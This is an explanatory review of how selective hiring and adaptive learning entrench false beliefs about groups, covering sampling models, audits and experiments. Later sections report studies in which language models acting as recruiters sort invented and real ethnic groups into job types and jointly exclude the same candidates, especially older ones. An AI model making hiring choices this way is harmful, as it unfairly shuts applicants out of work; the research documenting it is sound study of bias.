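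The second advertiser may not care who gets the technical job. Dwork and Ilvento cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which adverts intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because certain groups' attention was in high demand. An employer could also do this deliberately. In another example from Dwork and Ilvento, an employer wants men for a technical role and knows that women's CVs mention teamwork more often. It heavily promotes a second job in teamwork management, with a single opening, so that fewer women see the technical one. If the women it diverts are also the stronger technical candidates, the women who still apply will be weaker than average, and careful selection among them won't make up for the loss.

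Trying to restore parity can hide the problem. Dwork and Ilvento imagine that companies selling household goods outbid a recruiter for the attention of new mothers. The recruiter notices that too few women see its adverts, so it bids more for women in general. It then reaches more women without children, which makes the overall figures for men and women equal, but mothers still don't see the job. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing at random which advertiser gets each space, with the same odds for every viewer, and only then applying that advertiser's classifier, though this leaves some spaces unused.

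### A spreadsheet sorted by surname

The order of candidates can be unfair without anyone intending harm. Dwork and Ilvento describe a bank that uses a fair classifier to categorise loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Loan officers see only the category. The review tool hides surnames, but the spreadsheet software it is built on sorts applications by surname by default. If the bank can make only a limited number of loans, people called Adams and Alvarez are more likely to get one than people called Zhang and Zou.

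This is unfair to people with late surnames, but it wouldn't by itself give them a bad track record. Everyone in a category is about equally likely to repay, so the few people called Zhang who get loans should repay as often as those called Adams. The order can damage their record only if it affects how likely the chosen people are to repay, or how the bank assesses them.

Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, found conditions at a large European company under which the order of candidates can decide who is chosen. Its recruiters used a hiring platform that could sort candidates by fields such as surname. They aimed to spend about a minute on each person and often had to meet quotas, usually for gender. They sometimes searched the whole list and sometimes only part of it, looking mainly for people who met the minimum requirements.

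Searching the whole list and stopping early have very different effects in the example with 50 men and 50 women. The table assumes that the men are still ordered from best to worst and the women from worst to best.

| How the employer fills each group's five places | Average score, men | Average score, women | Men read | Women read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five to arrive | 48 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
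| First five who score at least 40 | 48 | 42 | 5 | 44 |
| Best five on the whole list | 48 | 48 | 50 | 50 |

A minimum requirement removes most but not all of the gap. It also means the employer chooses the men in five minutes and is still reading women's applications after forty. This wouldn't affect a computer that scores everyone consistently. To represent a human screener, Alvarez and colleagues add to each score an error that depends on how tired the screener has become. In their simulations, a tiring screener could meet the quota and still treat similar candidates differently.

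Tiredness can worsen or improve the group's record, depending on the kind of error it causes. A screener who becomes careless will accept some women who score below the minimum, which will worsen the record. One who becomes harsher may improve it. If she marks everyone three points too low by the time she reaches the stronger women, she will accept those who score 43 to 47 instead of 40 to 44. Alvarez and colleagues also cite a study of college admissions by Echterhoff and colleagues, which found that the same applicant does better after weaker applicants than after stronger ones. That would favour the women in this queue, since each of them follows someone weaker.

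The quotas at this company set each group's share of the people selected, not its acceptance rate. Dwork and Ilvento show that such a quota can make individual fairness impossible, whatever order the candidates are considered in. Suppose one group has one person at each score from 1 to 10, and a second group has five people at each score. The employer must fill 20 places, half from each group. It has to accept everyone in the smaller group, whose average is 5.5. If it takes the best ten from the larger group, they will average 9.5. The two groups have the same mix of ability, but their records will differ because the employer could be selective with only one of them.

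### Thirty million grades

University grading provides real data on alphabetical order. Canvas, a widely used system for managing university courses, shows students' work to graders in order of surname unless they change the setting. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) covers human-graded work at a large American public university from 2014 to 2022. When graders worked in alphabetical order, students whose surnames began with A were graded 8th on average, and those whose surnames began with Z were graded 40th.

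Pei and colleagues found that graders gave lower marks to work they reached later. They compared submissions marked by the same grader and adjusted for students' earlier grades, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics. Work graded between 50th and 60th scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. The drop was slightly larger, 0.26, among assignments that graders had marked in roughly random order, so it doesn't simply reflect differences between students with early and late surnames.

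The best evidence on surnames comes from graders who worked backwards from Z to A. They gave lower marks to students with early surnames, reversing the usual pattern. If students with late surnames did worse work, they should have had lower marks in either order. Graders chose their own order, so this isn't a randomised experiment, but the reversal is hard to explain unless position in the order affects marks.

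The size of the disadvantage for late surnames is less clear. According to the paper's text, students with surnames from U to Z scored 0.15 standard deviations lower under alphabetical grading than under random grading, but the scale on its graph extends only to 0.02. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reported a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 for surnames from A to E and a loss of 0.3 for later ones. That would roughly fit the graph if the standard deviation of marks were about 15 points, so the graph's smaller scale seems more likely to be right.

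Graders might mark later work more harshly because they have become better at finding mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue against this explanation because students whose work was graded later asked for more regrades, even after adjusting for their marks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers dated each submission by the last change to its grade. A successful regrade request could therefore have made work graded early appear to have been graded late. They also found that when graders worked in alphabetical order, students with surnames late in the alphabet asked for more regrades. The dating problem can't explain this as easily, but the differences were tiny.

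Sorting by surname puts the same students at the back every time. If the order changed each week, a student graded 50th one week might be 5th the next, and a single unlucky position would matter little. Pei and colleagues found that the effect of grading order carried over into final course grades, which employers may see without knowing the order in which students were graded.

A default alphabetical order can also put one ethnic group later in the grading queue than another, even though it takes no account of ethnicity. Asian students made up 31% of the sample with surnames from U to Z, but only 14% of those with surnames from A to E. Pei and colleagues didn't estimate how much of any difference between ethnic groups was due to grading order.

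Students with surnames from U to Z had the highest average marks of any alphabetical group, even though being graded late lowered their marks. Anyone looking for discrimination by comparing averages would have missed this effect.

### False rankings and recovery

A list can also affect people's choices by showing them what others think. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd astray*, tested this in an artificial online music market by inverting the songs' popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. The false information weakened the relationship between how appealing songs were and how popular they became. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that a misleading ranking can harm whoever relies on it. Salganik and Watts call their results "partial and speculative".

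A false ranking need not be permanent. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option might recover even if most people follow the crowd. Some people choose it because it is better, despite its low popularity. Their choices make it more popular, which gives others a reason to choose it too, and it may eventually take the lead.

Both works concern choices between individual options, and the experiment used songs, so neither shows that people will draw conclusions about a whole group from a few of its members. Songs can also recover from a poor ranking more easily than job applicants can. Thousands of listeners can each try an unpopular song in a few minutes, whereas the employer with five places for women can try only five of them, and the ranking leads it to choose the weaker candidates.

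## Why a low estimate is not corrected once selection stops

An employer that misjudges a group can discover its mistake only by continuing to hire from that group. If it rates the group too highly, it hires more members, sees some perform worse than expected and lowers its rating. An employer that rates the group too low stops hiring from it, so it gets no new results that could correct its rating. The track-record argument depends on the employer still observing enough members of each group to correct its errors, which is much less likely for an underrated group than for an overrated one.

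Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but the learner also spends longer on options that are poor.

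People go back to restaurants they liked and avoid the ones where they had a bad meal, so they rarely find out that the bad meal was a fluke (*The Hot Stove Effect*, 2023). *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) applies the same reasoning to impressions of people. Bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people avoid those they dislike. These impressions are more likely to change when people meet often, as colleagues may have to, but an employer can stop inviting applicants from S.

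### Two trial hires

Suppose that 60% of hires succeed, whether they come from group S or group T. The employer knows T's success rate from years of hiring but has never hired from S. It therefore hires two people from S as a trial and rates the group by the share who succeed. If that rating is below 60%, the employer stops hiring from S. Otherwise, it hires ten more people from the group.

| Result of the trial | Probability | S's rating after the trial | S's expected rating in the end |
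|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.36 | 100% | 67% |
| One succeeds | 0.48 | 50% | 50% |
| Neither succeeds | 0.16 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all trials | | 60% | 48% |

The employer keeps hiring from S only if both trial hires succeed, so it drops an equally good group 64% of the time. The ratings average exactly 60% when the trial ends, so the bias arises only afterwards. When the employer keeps S, about six of the next ten hires succeed and the inflated rating of 100% falls towards the true rate. The ratings of 50% and 0% never change because those employers have stopped hiring from S, so the average falls to 48% even though every employer has counted correctly.

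Even if 70% of hires from S would succeed, the employer would drop the group 51% of the time, and would then never learn that it had given up the better source of workers.

A larger trial offers limited protection against wrongly dropping a group. With 20 trial hires, the employer drops an equal group 40% of the time, and this rises towards 50% as the trial grows, because the average of an equal group is about as likely to fall just below 60% as just above it. The errors in the average become smaller, but the employer still excludes S completely if it is only one point behind. Repeated reviews make wrongful exclusion more likely. If the employer starts with two hires and then checks S's average after each further one, it will have dropped an equal group 78% of the time by the tenth hire. With enough hires, it is certain to drop the group, because an average that fluctuates around T's rate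 must eventually fall below it.

The employer could be more cautious about such a small sample. Suppose it begins by assuming that S resembles T, and gives this assumption as much weight as ten earlier hires of whom six succeeded. If one of two hires from S then succeeds, S's rating falls only to 58%. This rating is more accurate, but it is still below 60%, so the employer drops S exactly as often as before.

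### Hiring fewer people instead of none

Few employers shut a group out completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of university A but hires some from university B when too few from A accept its offers. Denrell proves that the bias remains whenever better early results lead to a larger later sample. The expected average of all the results is then below the true mean, whatever their distribution.

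In one of Denrell's examples, results vary around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero 59% of the time, because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected +0.17 after ten more results, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −0.67 after one more.

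This bias is larger when results vary more, and it fades as observations accumulate. An employer that keeps hiring a few people from S will therefore eventually correct its mistake, while one that stops completely cannot. But the record may be misleading for years, and a manager who reads it in the meantime cannot see that S's bad start had more influence than T's.

Perfectly rational learning removes only part of the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who weigh each new result correctly against what they already believed, are right on average even when they sample less after a bad start. But if the quantities involved are normally distributed, most of these learners end up with estimates below the true average of the options they might have faced, while a minority overestimate by a larger amount and balance them out. If many employers learned about equally good groups in this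 way, more than half could end up underestimating those groups.

### Audits with half the outcomes missing

Because of selective labels, an auditor looking for the mistake also lacks the results of rejected applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal results among accepted people don't show that a system is fair to everybody who applied. In one of their cases, the auditor tests for equal opportunity by comparing acceptance rates only among accepted people who succeeded. Both groups then have a rate of 100%, however the system treats them.

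The auditor could use a model to predict how the rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues work out what this does to the apparent difference in qualifications between two groups:

apparent gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the employer rejects, and ε is the model's average error about those people. Suppose S (group 1) and T (group 0) are equally qualified and the employer rejects 80% of each. The model is right about T but underestimates the rejected members of S by an average of 20 percentage points. The auditor will then find S to be 16 points less qualified than T. If the employer rejects everyone from S, the apparent gap grows to 20 points, because the audit's estimate for S then consists entirely of the predictions it was supposed to check.

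### A market that shares its records

The two-hire example leaves out differences between applicants. In it, the employer also loses nothing by dropping S, because a hire from T succeeds just as often. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) study a market in which applicants differ and employers lose by excluding a group.

In their model, N firms hire one worker each, in sequence. Every firm receives the same number of candidates from each group. It sees their group and their characteristics, such as exam scores, but learns a worker's skill only after hiring. All the firms share their records. Each hires the candidate it expects to be best, without prejudice and without caring what later firms might learn from its choice. A candidate's skill is

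yᵢ = xᵢ′θ_g + εᵢ,

where xᵢ stands for the candidate's characteristics, θ_g for how strongly those characteristics predict skill in group g, and εᵢ for everything the firm can't predict.

The firms don't know θ_g, so they estimate it from past hires, with a separate regression for each group. Komiyama and Noda justify this by pointing out that the same document can mean different things for different people. They cite a study that found systematic differences between recommendation letters for women and men applying to medical faculties. In their main theorems, however, the true θ is the same for both groups, which the firms don't know. Any difference between the estimates for the two groups is therefore an error.

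In an initial phase, the firms have to hire some workers from each group to provide data. Komiyama and Noda call a group perpetually underestimated if no firm hires any of its members after that phase.

They measure the cost of mistakes by regret, which is the total skill that firms lose by not hiring the best available candidate:

Reg(N) = Σ (max qᵢ − q_hired),

where qᵢ = xᵢ′θ_g is the best possible prediction of a candidate's skill, and the sum runs over all hires after the initial phase. If the firms never learn, the average loss per hire stays the same and regret grows in proportion to N. If they do learn, the loss per hire shrinks. Regret that grows with √N, for example, rises only tenfold when the number of hires rises a hundredfold. Perpetual underestimation produces the first kind. With ten candidates from T and one from S, the best candidate comes from S in one round in 11, and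 every time the firm hires somebody worse.

The outcome depends on how many candidates each group has. Komiyama and Noda prove that if each round has one candidate from each group, expected regret over N hires grows no faster than about √N, so the firms eventually correct their mistake. If each round instead has one candidate from S and more than log₂ N from T, there is a substantial probability that no firm hires from S again, and expected regret grows in proportion to N. (Both growth rates ignore logarithmic factors.) This threshold is low, about ten candidates from T per round for a thousand hires and 20 for a million.

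An early underestimate does less damage when there are few competitors. Suppose candidates have one relevant characteristic, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, as in Komiyama and Noda's simulations. Firms have estimated θ correctly for T but at half its true value for S. If one candidate from each group applies, the one from T is weak enough for the one from S to look better in about one round in four, and each such hire improves the estimate for S. If ten candidates from T and one from S apply, all ten look worse than the one from S in fewer than one round in a thousand.

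The logarithm comes from the same kind of calculation. Each candidate from T has a one in two chance of being below average, so the chance that all K candidates in a round are below average is 1 in 2ᴷ. Once K exceeds log₂ N, that chance is less than 1 in N, and there is a good chance it never happens in N rounds. If it never happens and S's initial hires did badly enough, S's candidates will always look worse than the best from T.

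Komiyama and Noda ran 4,000 simulations of 1,000 hires each, starting with only two minority hires, as in the earlier example. Firms rarely shut out the minority when each group had two candidates per round, but they did so more often as the number of majority candidates rose to 10, 30 and 100.

"Perpetual" is a slight exaggeration, because it means for all N hires and not for ever, though even a thousand hires is long enough to matter to the people waiting. If the number of candidates is fixed and their characteristics follow a normal distribution, there will eventually be a round in which everybody from T looks very poor. The theorem avoids this by requiring a larger pool from T when N is larger. Its proof covers only the case of one characteristic.

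The equal-numbers theorem also gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to, because its bound on regret contains a factor that rises steeply as candidates become more alike. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1, with the mean still at 3, makes this factor about 50 times larger. The firms would still learn eventually, but possibly very slowly.

### Can varied candidates do the exploring?

Researchers call a learner greedy if it always chooses what looks best at the moment. The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option partly to learn about it. Exploration raises ethical problems when the options affect people. A doctor may not want to help future patients by giving a current patient the treatment that looks worse, and a parole board may not want to release someone it considers dangerous. Two groups of researchers therefore asked when a greedy learner can do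 without deliberate exploration, and they reached more optimistic conclusions than Komiyama and Noda did.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider a decision-maker who sees one person at a time and chooses between two options, such as two treatments. The decision-maker keeps a separate estimate of how well each option works for people with given characteristics X. Their main condition, "covariate diversity", is that for some positive number λ₀ and every possible vector u,

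λ_min(E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]) ≥ λ₀.

If the vector u is the difference between the two current estimates, the part in curly brackets picks out the people for whom the first option looks at least as good. The condition requires these people to vary in every relevant direction, however wrong the estimates are. Each option then always looks best for some minimum share of people, so the greedy learner keeps trying both. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under some further standard assumptions, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions, the best rate any method can achieve.

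The condition is strict, and the two-hire example doesn't meet it. That employer ignores individual characteristics, so once S's rating is below T's, S looks worse every time. The same problem arises in any model with a general bonus or penalty for group membership, because a large enough penalty outweighs every individual strength. Bastani and colleagues show that a greedy learner can fail permanently when the condition doesn't hold, and they propose a method that starts greedily and explores only if a test indicates that learning has stalled.

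In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) assume less variety in the options. They let an adversary choose each option's characteristics, then add a small amount of random noise. If one formula predicts the results of all the options, the greedy learner succeeds without any initial data, because each result gives it information about every option. If each option has its own formula, the learner needs a "warm start", a minimum number of observations of each option. This number grows as the noise shrinks, but not with the number of later decisions. Without a large enough warm start, regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions in some simple cases.

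The results don't contradict each other, because they assume different kinds of competition.

| Result | Who or what competes in each round | What the learner estimates | Does greedy choice work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Two options for one person | One formula per option | Yes, with covariate diversity |
| Kannan and colleagues, shared formula | Any number of options | One formula for all | Yes, with a little noise |
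| Kannan and colleagues, separate formulas | Any number of options | One formula per option | Yes, with noise and a warm start |
| Komiyama and Noda, equal numbers | One candidate from each group | One formula per group | Yes |
| Komiyama and Noda, unequal numbers | One candidate from S, more than log₂ N from T | One formula per group | Often not |

Komiyama and Noda attribute the difference to the earlier work treating every option as its own group. In their model, ten candidates from T all benefit from one formula that the firms know well, and the candidate from S has to beat the best of them. A job with many applicants from the majority is closer to this model than to a choice between two treatments. The problem is less severe for a lender that approves everyone above a cut-off. Applicants from S have to beat only the cut-off, so the strongest of them may still get loans however many people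 from T apply.

A single formula for everybody would also prevent this failure, since the firms would learn about S from the people they hired from T. But it would be inaccurate for S if the same characteristics meant different things in the two groups, which was the reason for separate formulas.

Some practical evidence supports greedy learning. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400. But regret adds up losses over all decisions, so a method can have low regret while neglecting a small group. Kannan and colleagues say explicitly that their argument provides no guarantee about options that are rarely the best, because ignoring these options adds little to the learner's regret, though it may greatly harm members of a small minority.

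### When many employers use one model

Mistakes about S are less harmful when employers make them separately. Suppose ten employers each run their own trial of two hires. Each has a 64% chance of dropping S, but the chance that all ten do so is only about 1%. If all ten instead rely on one rating based on the same two hires, the chance that they all drop S is 64%. On average 6.4 employers drop S in both cases, but with the shared rating, either all ten drop S or none do.

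Pooling the data is better than copying one small trial. If the ten employers combine their 20 trial hires, the chance that S's rating falls below 60% is 40%. When it does, all ten stop hiring from S, so there are no new results to correct the rating. In Komiyama and Noda's market, all the firms likewise share one set of records. They argue that sharing less would slow down learning and make underestimation worse. That is a fair point about the accuracy of a common estimate, but firms with separate records would also make different mistakes, and some would go on hiring from S.

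Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" in valuations that many people form together, such as online reviews. Customers avoid products with poor reviews, and most reviews come from buyers, so a product with an undeservedly poor average attracts few of the buyers whose reviews could raise it.

Employers that buy different AI systems may still get similar judgements. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open language models from ten companies, each in two versions. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the post-trained version had further training to make it a useful assistant. The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two profiles and asked it whom to call for an interview. They covered 76 occupations and varied the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, sex and age.

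A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other person more than half the time. This was true of 5.6% of candidates with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If each model had rejected half the candidates, the figure would have been about 1% had the models decided independently and 50% had they always agreed.

Most of the increase doesn't seem to come from prejudice. The post-trained models gave more weight to skills, degrees and job history, and were more consistent with one another in judging who was better qualified. But their exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because of age. The average was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training lowered older candidates' chances of an interview by about 3.6 percentage points, with a drop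 in eight of the ten models. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates, so a shared bias need not follow the familiar pattern of human discrimination.

Bone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues on large American employers. Those employers were on average 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, but the gap varied greatly between employers. An applicant whom one firm treated badly could reasonably hope for a different answer from another.

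The test is a limited guide to real hiring because the models saw short profiles instead of full CVs, each vacancy had only two candidates, and the largest model had 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The models also didn't learn from the results of their choices, so the study measures how often they reject the same people, but not whether a bad record then builds up. Still, when competitors' models reject the same applicant, an employer loses one of the few ways it could discover its mistake, since it might otherwise hear that the applicant was doing well at a competitor.

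## Experiments and field studies on judging groups from early results

Models of learning show how an employer could keep underrating a group, but not whether real people and AI systems do. Experiments can test this, because the researchers set each group's true success rate and so know when a belief about the group is false. Researchers who study real workplaces don't have this knowledge, but the decisions they observe have real consequences.

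### Four invented peoples

Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, built an online game set in the invented Toma City, which had four groups called Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. Players ran a small business there and chose one person to help them in each of 40 rounds. They earned a point, worth one cent, each time the person helped. Players didn't know that, in the main version, members of every group helped 90% of the time. They could therefore expect to earn about 36 cents whomever they chose.

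The main comparison in the first experiment involved 100 people. Fifty-five chose their own helpers, and the computer assigned the other 45 ten helpers from each group. Those who chose picked their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. Afterwards, everyone estimated how often each group would help in 100 attempts. Among those who chose, the estimates averaged 86 for the group they had picked most and 42 for the one they had picked least. Among those assigned helpers, the averages for the groups ranged only from 76 to 93.

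A second experiment with 2,005 people added two conditions in which participants watched the game instead of playing it. The true figure was again 90 for every group.

| How participants met the groups | Average estimates for the four groups | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 32 |
| Watched another player's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 35 |
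| Watched those choices with the results in a different order | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 32 |
| Met ten members of each group | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 22 |

The last row shows that some of the gap doesn't come from choosing, since impressions of four equal groups will differ a little by chance. Free choice added about 10 points to the gap in this experiment, compared with 27 in the first. The smaller figure is more believable because it comes from a larger sample.

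People who only watched another player's game ended up with slightly more distorted views than people who chose for themselves, which Bai et al. hadn't predicted. A manager who inherits a predecessor's hiring records is in much the same position as these spectators.

The players needed no bad experience to neglect a group. To explain this, Bai et al. simulated a learner that uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against repeating what has worked. The learner keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the group with the highest draw. Its expected success rate for a group is

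(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2),

which is 1/2 for a group it has never tried. After one success with the Tufas, their rate rises to 2/3 and the others stay at 1/2, so the learner will probably choose the Tufas again. A second success takes them to 3/4. Since nine attempts in ten succeed, it rarely has a reason to try anyone else.

This explanation depends on the learner starting with a guess of 1/2 when the truth is 9/10. If members of every group helped only 10% of the time, the same learner would overrate the groups it hadn't tried. Some players may also have given low estimates because they didn't know, since 52 out of 100 is about what someone might say of a group they knew nothing about. A neglected group loses work either way, but someone who knows they are guessing should be easier to persuade than someone who believes they have seen the evidence.

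When all the groups were equally good, a false belief about three of them did not harm the player's results. In another version, the four groups helped 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time. Players mostly found the best group and estimated the rates more accurately, so they could learn when it benefited them.

### Sorting groups into kinds of work

In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske turned the game into one about hiring and ran it with 1,310 people. Players filled a series of vacancies for the mayor of Toma City, choosing from the same four groups, and earned more for successful hires. The jobs were 20 real occupations of four types, based on how warm and how competent people expect the workers to be. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. Every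 applicant had a 90% chance of succeeding in any job.

Players who made their own choices tended to reserve certain types of job for certain groups. One player mostly hired Aimas for jobs like doctor, Tufas for jobs like lawyer, Wekis for jobs like childcare aide and Rekus for jobs like janitor, and later rated Aimas as warm and competent and Rekus as neither. Players also generalised between similar jobs. A player who found that Rekus made good custodians might then hire them as cashiers and dishwashers, although no Reku had done either job.

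Bai and colleagues compared these players with others who watched the mayor hire at random. Those who chose for themselves spread their choices less evenly. Entropy, a measure of that evenness, was 0.476 lower (95% confidence interval 0.437 to 0.514). They also placed the groups 0.343 further apart in warmth and competence, though this estimate was less certain (0.089 to 0.597). Individuals varied a great deal, and few sorted the groups as neatly as the player who kept Rekus out of medicine.

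This harm differs from the complete exclusion in the earlier models because Rekus may get as many jobs as anyone else and still have no chance of becoming doctors. An employer may therefore have plenty of evidence about a group overall but almost none about its members in a particular type of work.

The players were online workers, not managers, and they lost nothing by sorting people. Bai and colleagues caution against applying the results to real hiring without further tests.

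### Language models as recruiters

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models play the hiring game. In each of 40 rounds, the model received a vacancy and one applicant from each group, chose one, and was told whether that person had succeeded. The earlier rounds stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt. Some prompts asked for an immediate answer, and others asked the model to reason first.

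To measure sorting, they used a stratification index:

SI = average over runs of [2 − average over groups of H(p)],

where p is the set of shares of a group's hires that went to each of the four types of job, and H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ is the entropy of those shares. If a group's hires are spread equally over all four types, H is 2. If they are split equally between two types, H is 1, and if they are all of one type, H is 0. The index therefore runs from 0, for no sorting, to 2, when each group does only one type of job. Even random assignment scores 0.25, because ten or so hires from a group rarely divide evenly among four types.

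| Who or what made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models sorted the groups far more strictly than people did, and two models nearly gave each group its own type of work. But the index measures segregation between types of job, not exclusion from work. A model that gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score 0, because Tufas would be equally common in every type. The main experiment also recorded only whom the models hired, so it doesn't show that they would have described the groups in stereotyped terms, as the human players did.

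### Did the models bring their biases with them?

If a model already associated the word "Tufa" with doctors before the game began, it should favour Tufas for medical jobs in every run. If it learned its preferences from the results of early hires, they should vary from run to run, because those results are random. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the jobs that each group received in different runs, using a measure that is 0 when the pattern is always the same and can't exceed 1. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47.

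They also replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the jobs with ones stereotypically associated with those groups. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted applicants strongly, with stratification index scores of 1.21 to 1.52. But variation between runs fell to 0.14–0.30, which suggests that the models were now mostly applying stereotypes they already had.

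The evidence that biases arose during play is good for most of the models but weaker for Claude Sonnet 4. When this model answered directly, variation between its runs was only 0.30. Variation would be about 0.75 if a model gave each group a single type of job, picked at random in each run, because two runs would agree a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the groups almost completely, so the low figure means that it often gave the same groups the same types of job in different runs. When it reasoned first, variation was 0.61.

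To rule out such initial preferences, Wu and colleagues also gave the models single vacancies with no earlier results to learn from, then combined 400 choices for each model and prompt. The stratification scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the models had no initial preferences, because random assignment would score 0.25. But that benchmark is based on 40 hires, and chance produces much smaller imbalances in 400. If a model hired from the four groups about equally often, random assignment would score only about 0.02. The highest score, 0.234, came from Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly, which is consistent with the low variation between its runs.

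### Harder jobs and fuller applications

A 90% success rate makes it easy to settle on the first group that does well. When success is rare, the first choice usually fails, so the employer has a reason to try another group. Bai and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 807 people. Those who played with lower success rates spread their hires more evenly, with entropy 0.402 higher than in the ordinary game. That increase is most of the 0.476 difference in entropy between chosen and random hiring in the main experiment.

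Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10% for the language models, leaving out o3 and DeepSeek-R1 because of the cost. Sorting decreased, but by very different amounts. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but 0.31 when it reasoned first. Only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning first scored below random assignment.

Few real jobs have a success rate of 10% or 90% for everybody. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each occupation and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the success rates. GPT-4o then scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first. These scores indicate much less sorting than the average model showed in the original game, but they are still two to three times the level for random assignment.

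In another version, the groups really did differ. Each was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. However, 40 hires provide little evidence. An employer that spread them evenly would see only two or three people from each group in each type of job, and if it then picked the group with the best results, it would be right about a third of the time. With 80 rounds, it would be right nearly 40% of the time, but the models stayed at 26.2%.

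Real applications also contain more than the name of a group. Wu and colleagues tested how extra information affected models that were resettling refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. When the models knew only ethnicity, their average score was 1.13. Adding each person's age and education lowered scores by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered them by 0.42, even though these have little to do with settling in a city. Most models relied less on ethnicity when they had extra details, but Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 in some cases when given age and education. An automated recruiter that reads full CVs might therefore sort people by group much less than the main experiment suggests.

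The refugee version also helps answer the objection that a language model has no use for points, because its instructions didn't mention points, only the aim of making successful placements. A similar version about assigning conscripts to military camps produced an average score of 1.26. But neither version had real consequences, and both gave the model immediate feedback on each decision. An employer may wait months to find out whether a new hire is good at the job, and may never get a clear answer.

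All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released more capable ones. Within each family that Wu and colleagues tested, newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models notice patterns in past results more readily, which does harm when the patterns are due to chance. However, Claude 3 Haiku's score is hard to interpret, which weakens the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high when both answered directly, which puts Claude 3 Haiku at about 0.22 or less, below random assignment. Claude 3 Haiku could have scored that low by rotating through the groups or by nearly always hiring from the same one.

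### Reputations among AI agents

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace in which every worker was an AI agent identified only by a number. The program assigned tasks at random, and each task had an 80% chance of success whichever agent did it. All the agents saw and discussed the results, then judged which jobs suited each colleague. In some runs, another agent later took over assigning tasks as the boss.

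Across all runs combined, no numbered agent was strongly associated with any job, but within a single run some agents became closely associated with particular jobs, with scores of 0.8 to 1.0. Guo and Xu measured how concentrated these opinions were by multiplying the leading job type's share by the natural logarithm of the number of types. With four types, the result is 0.35 if opinions are evenly spread and 1.39 if they all point to one type. It averaged about 0.7 under random assignment and 0.9 under an AI boss, equivalent to leading shares of roughly 50% and 65%.

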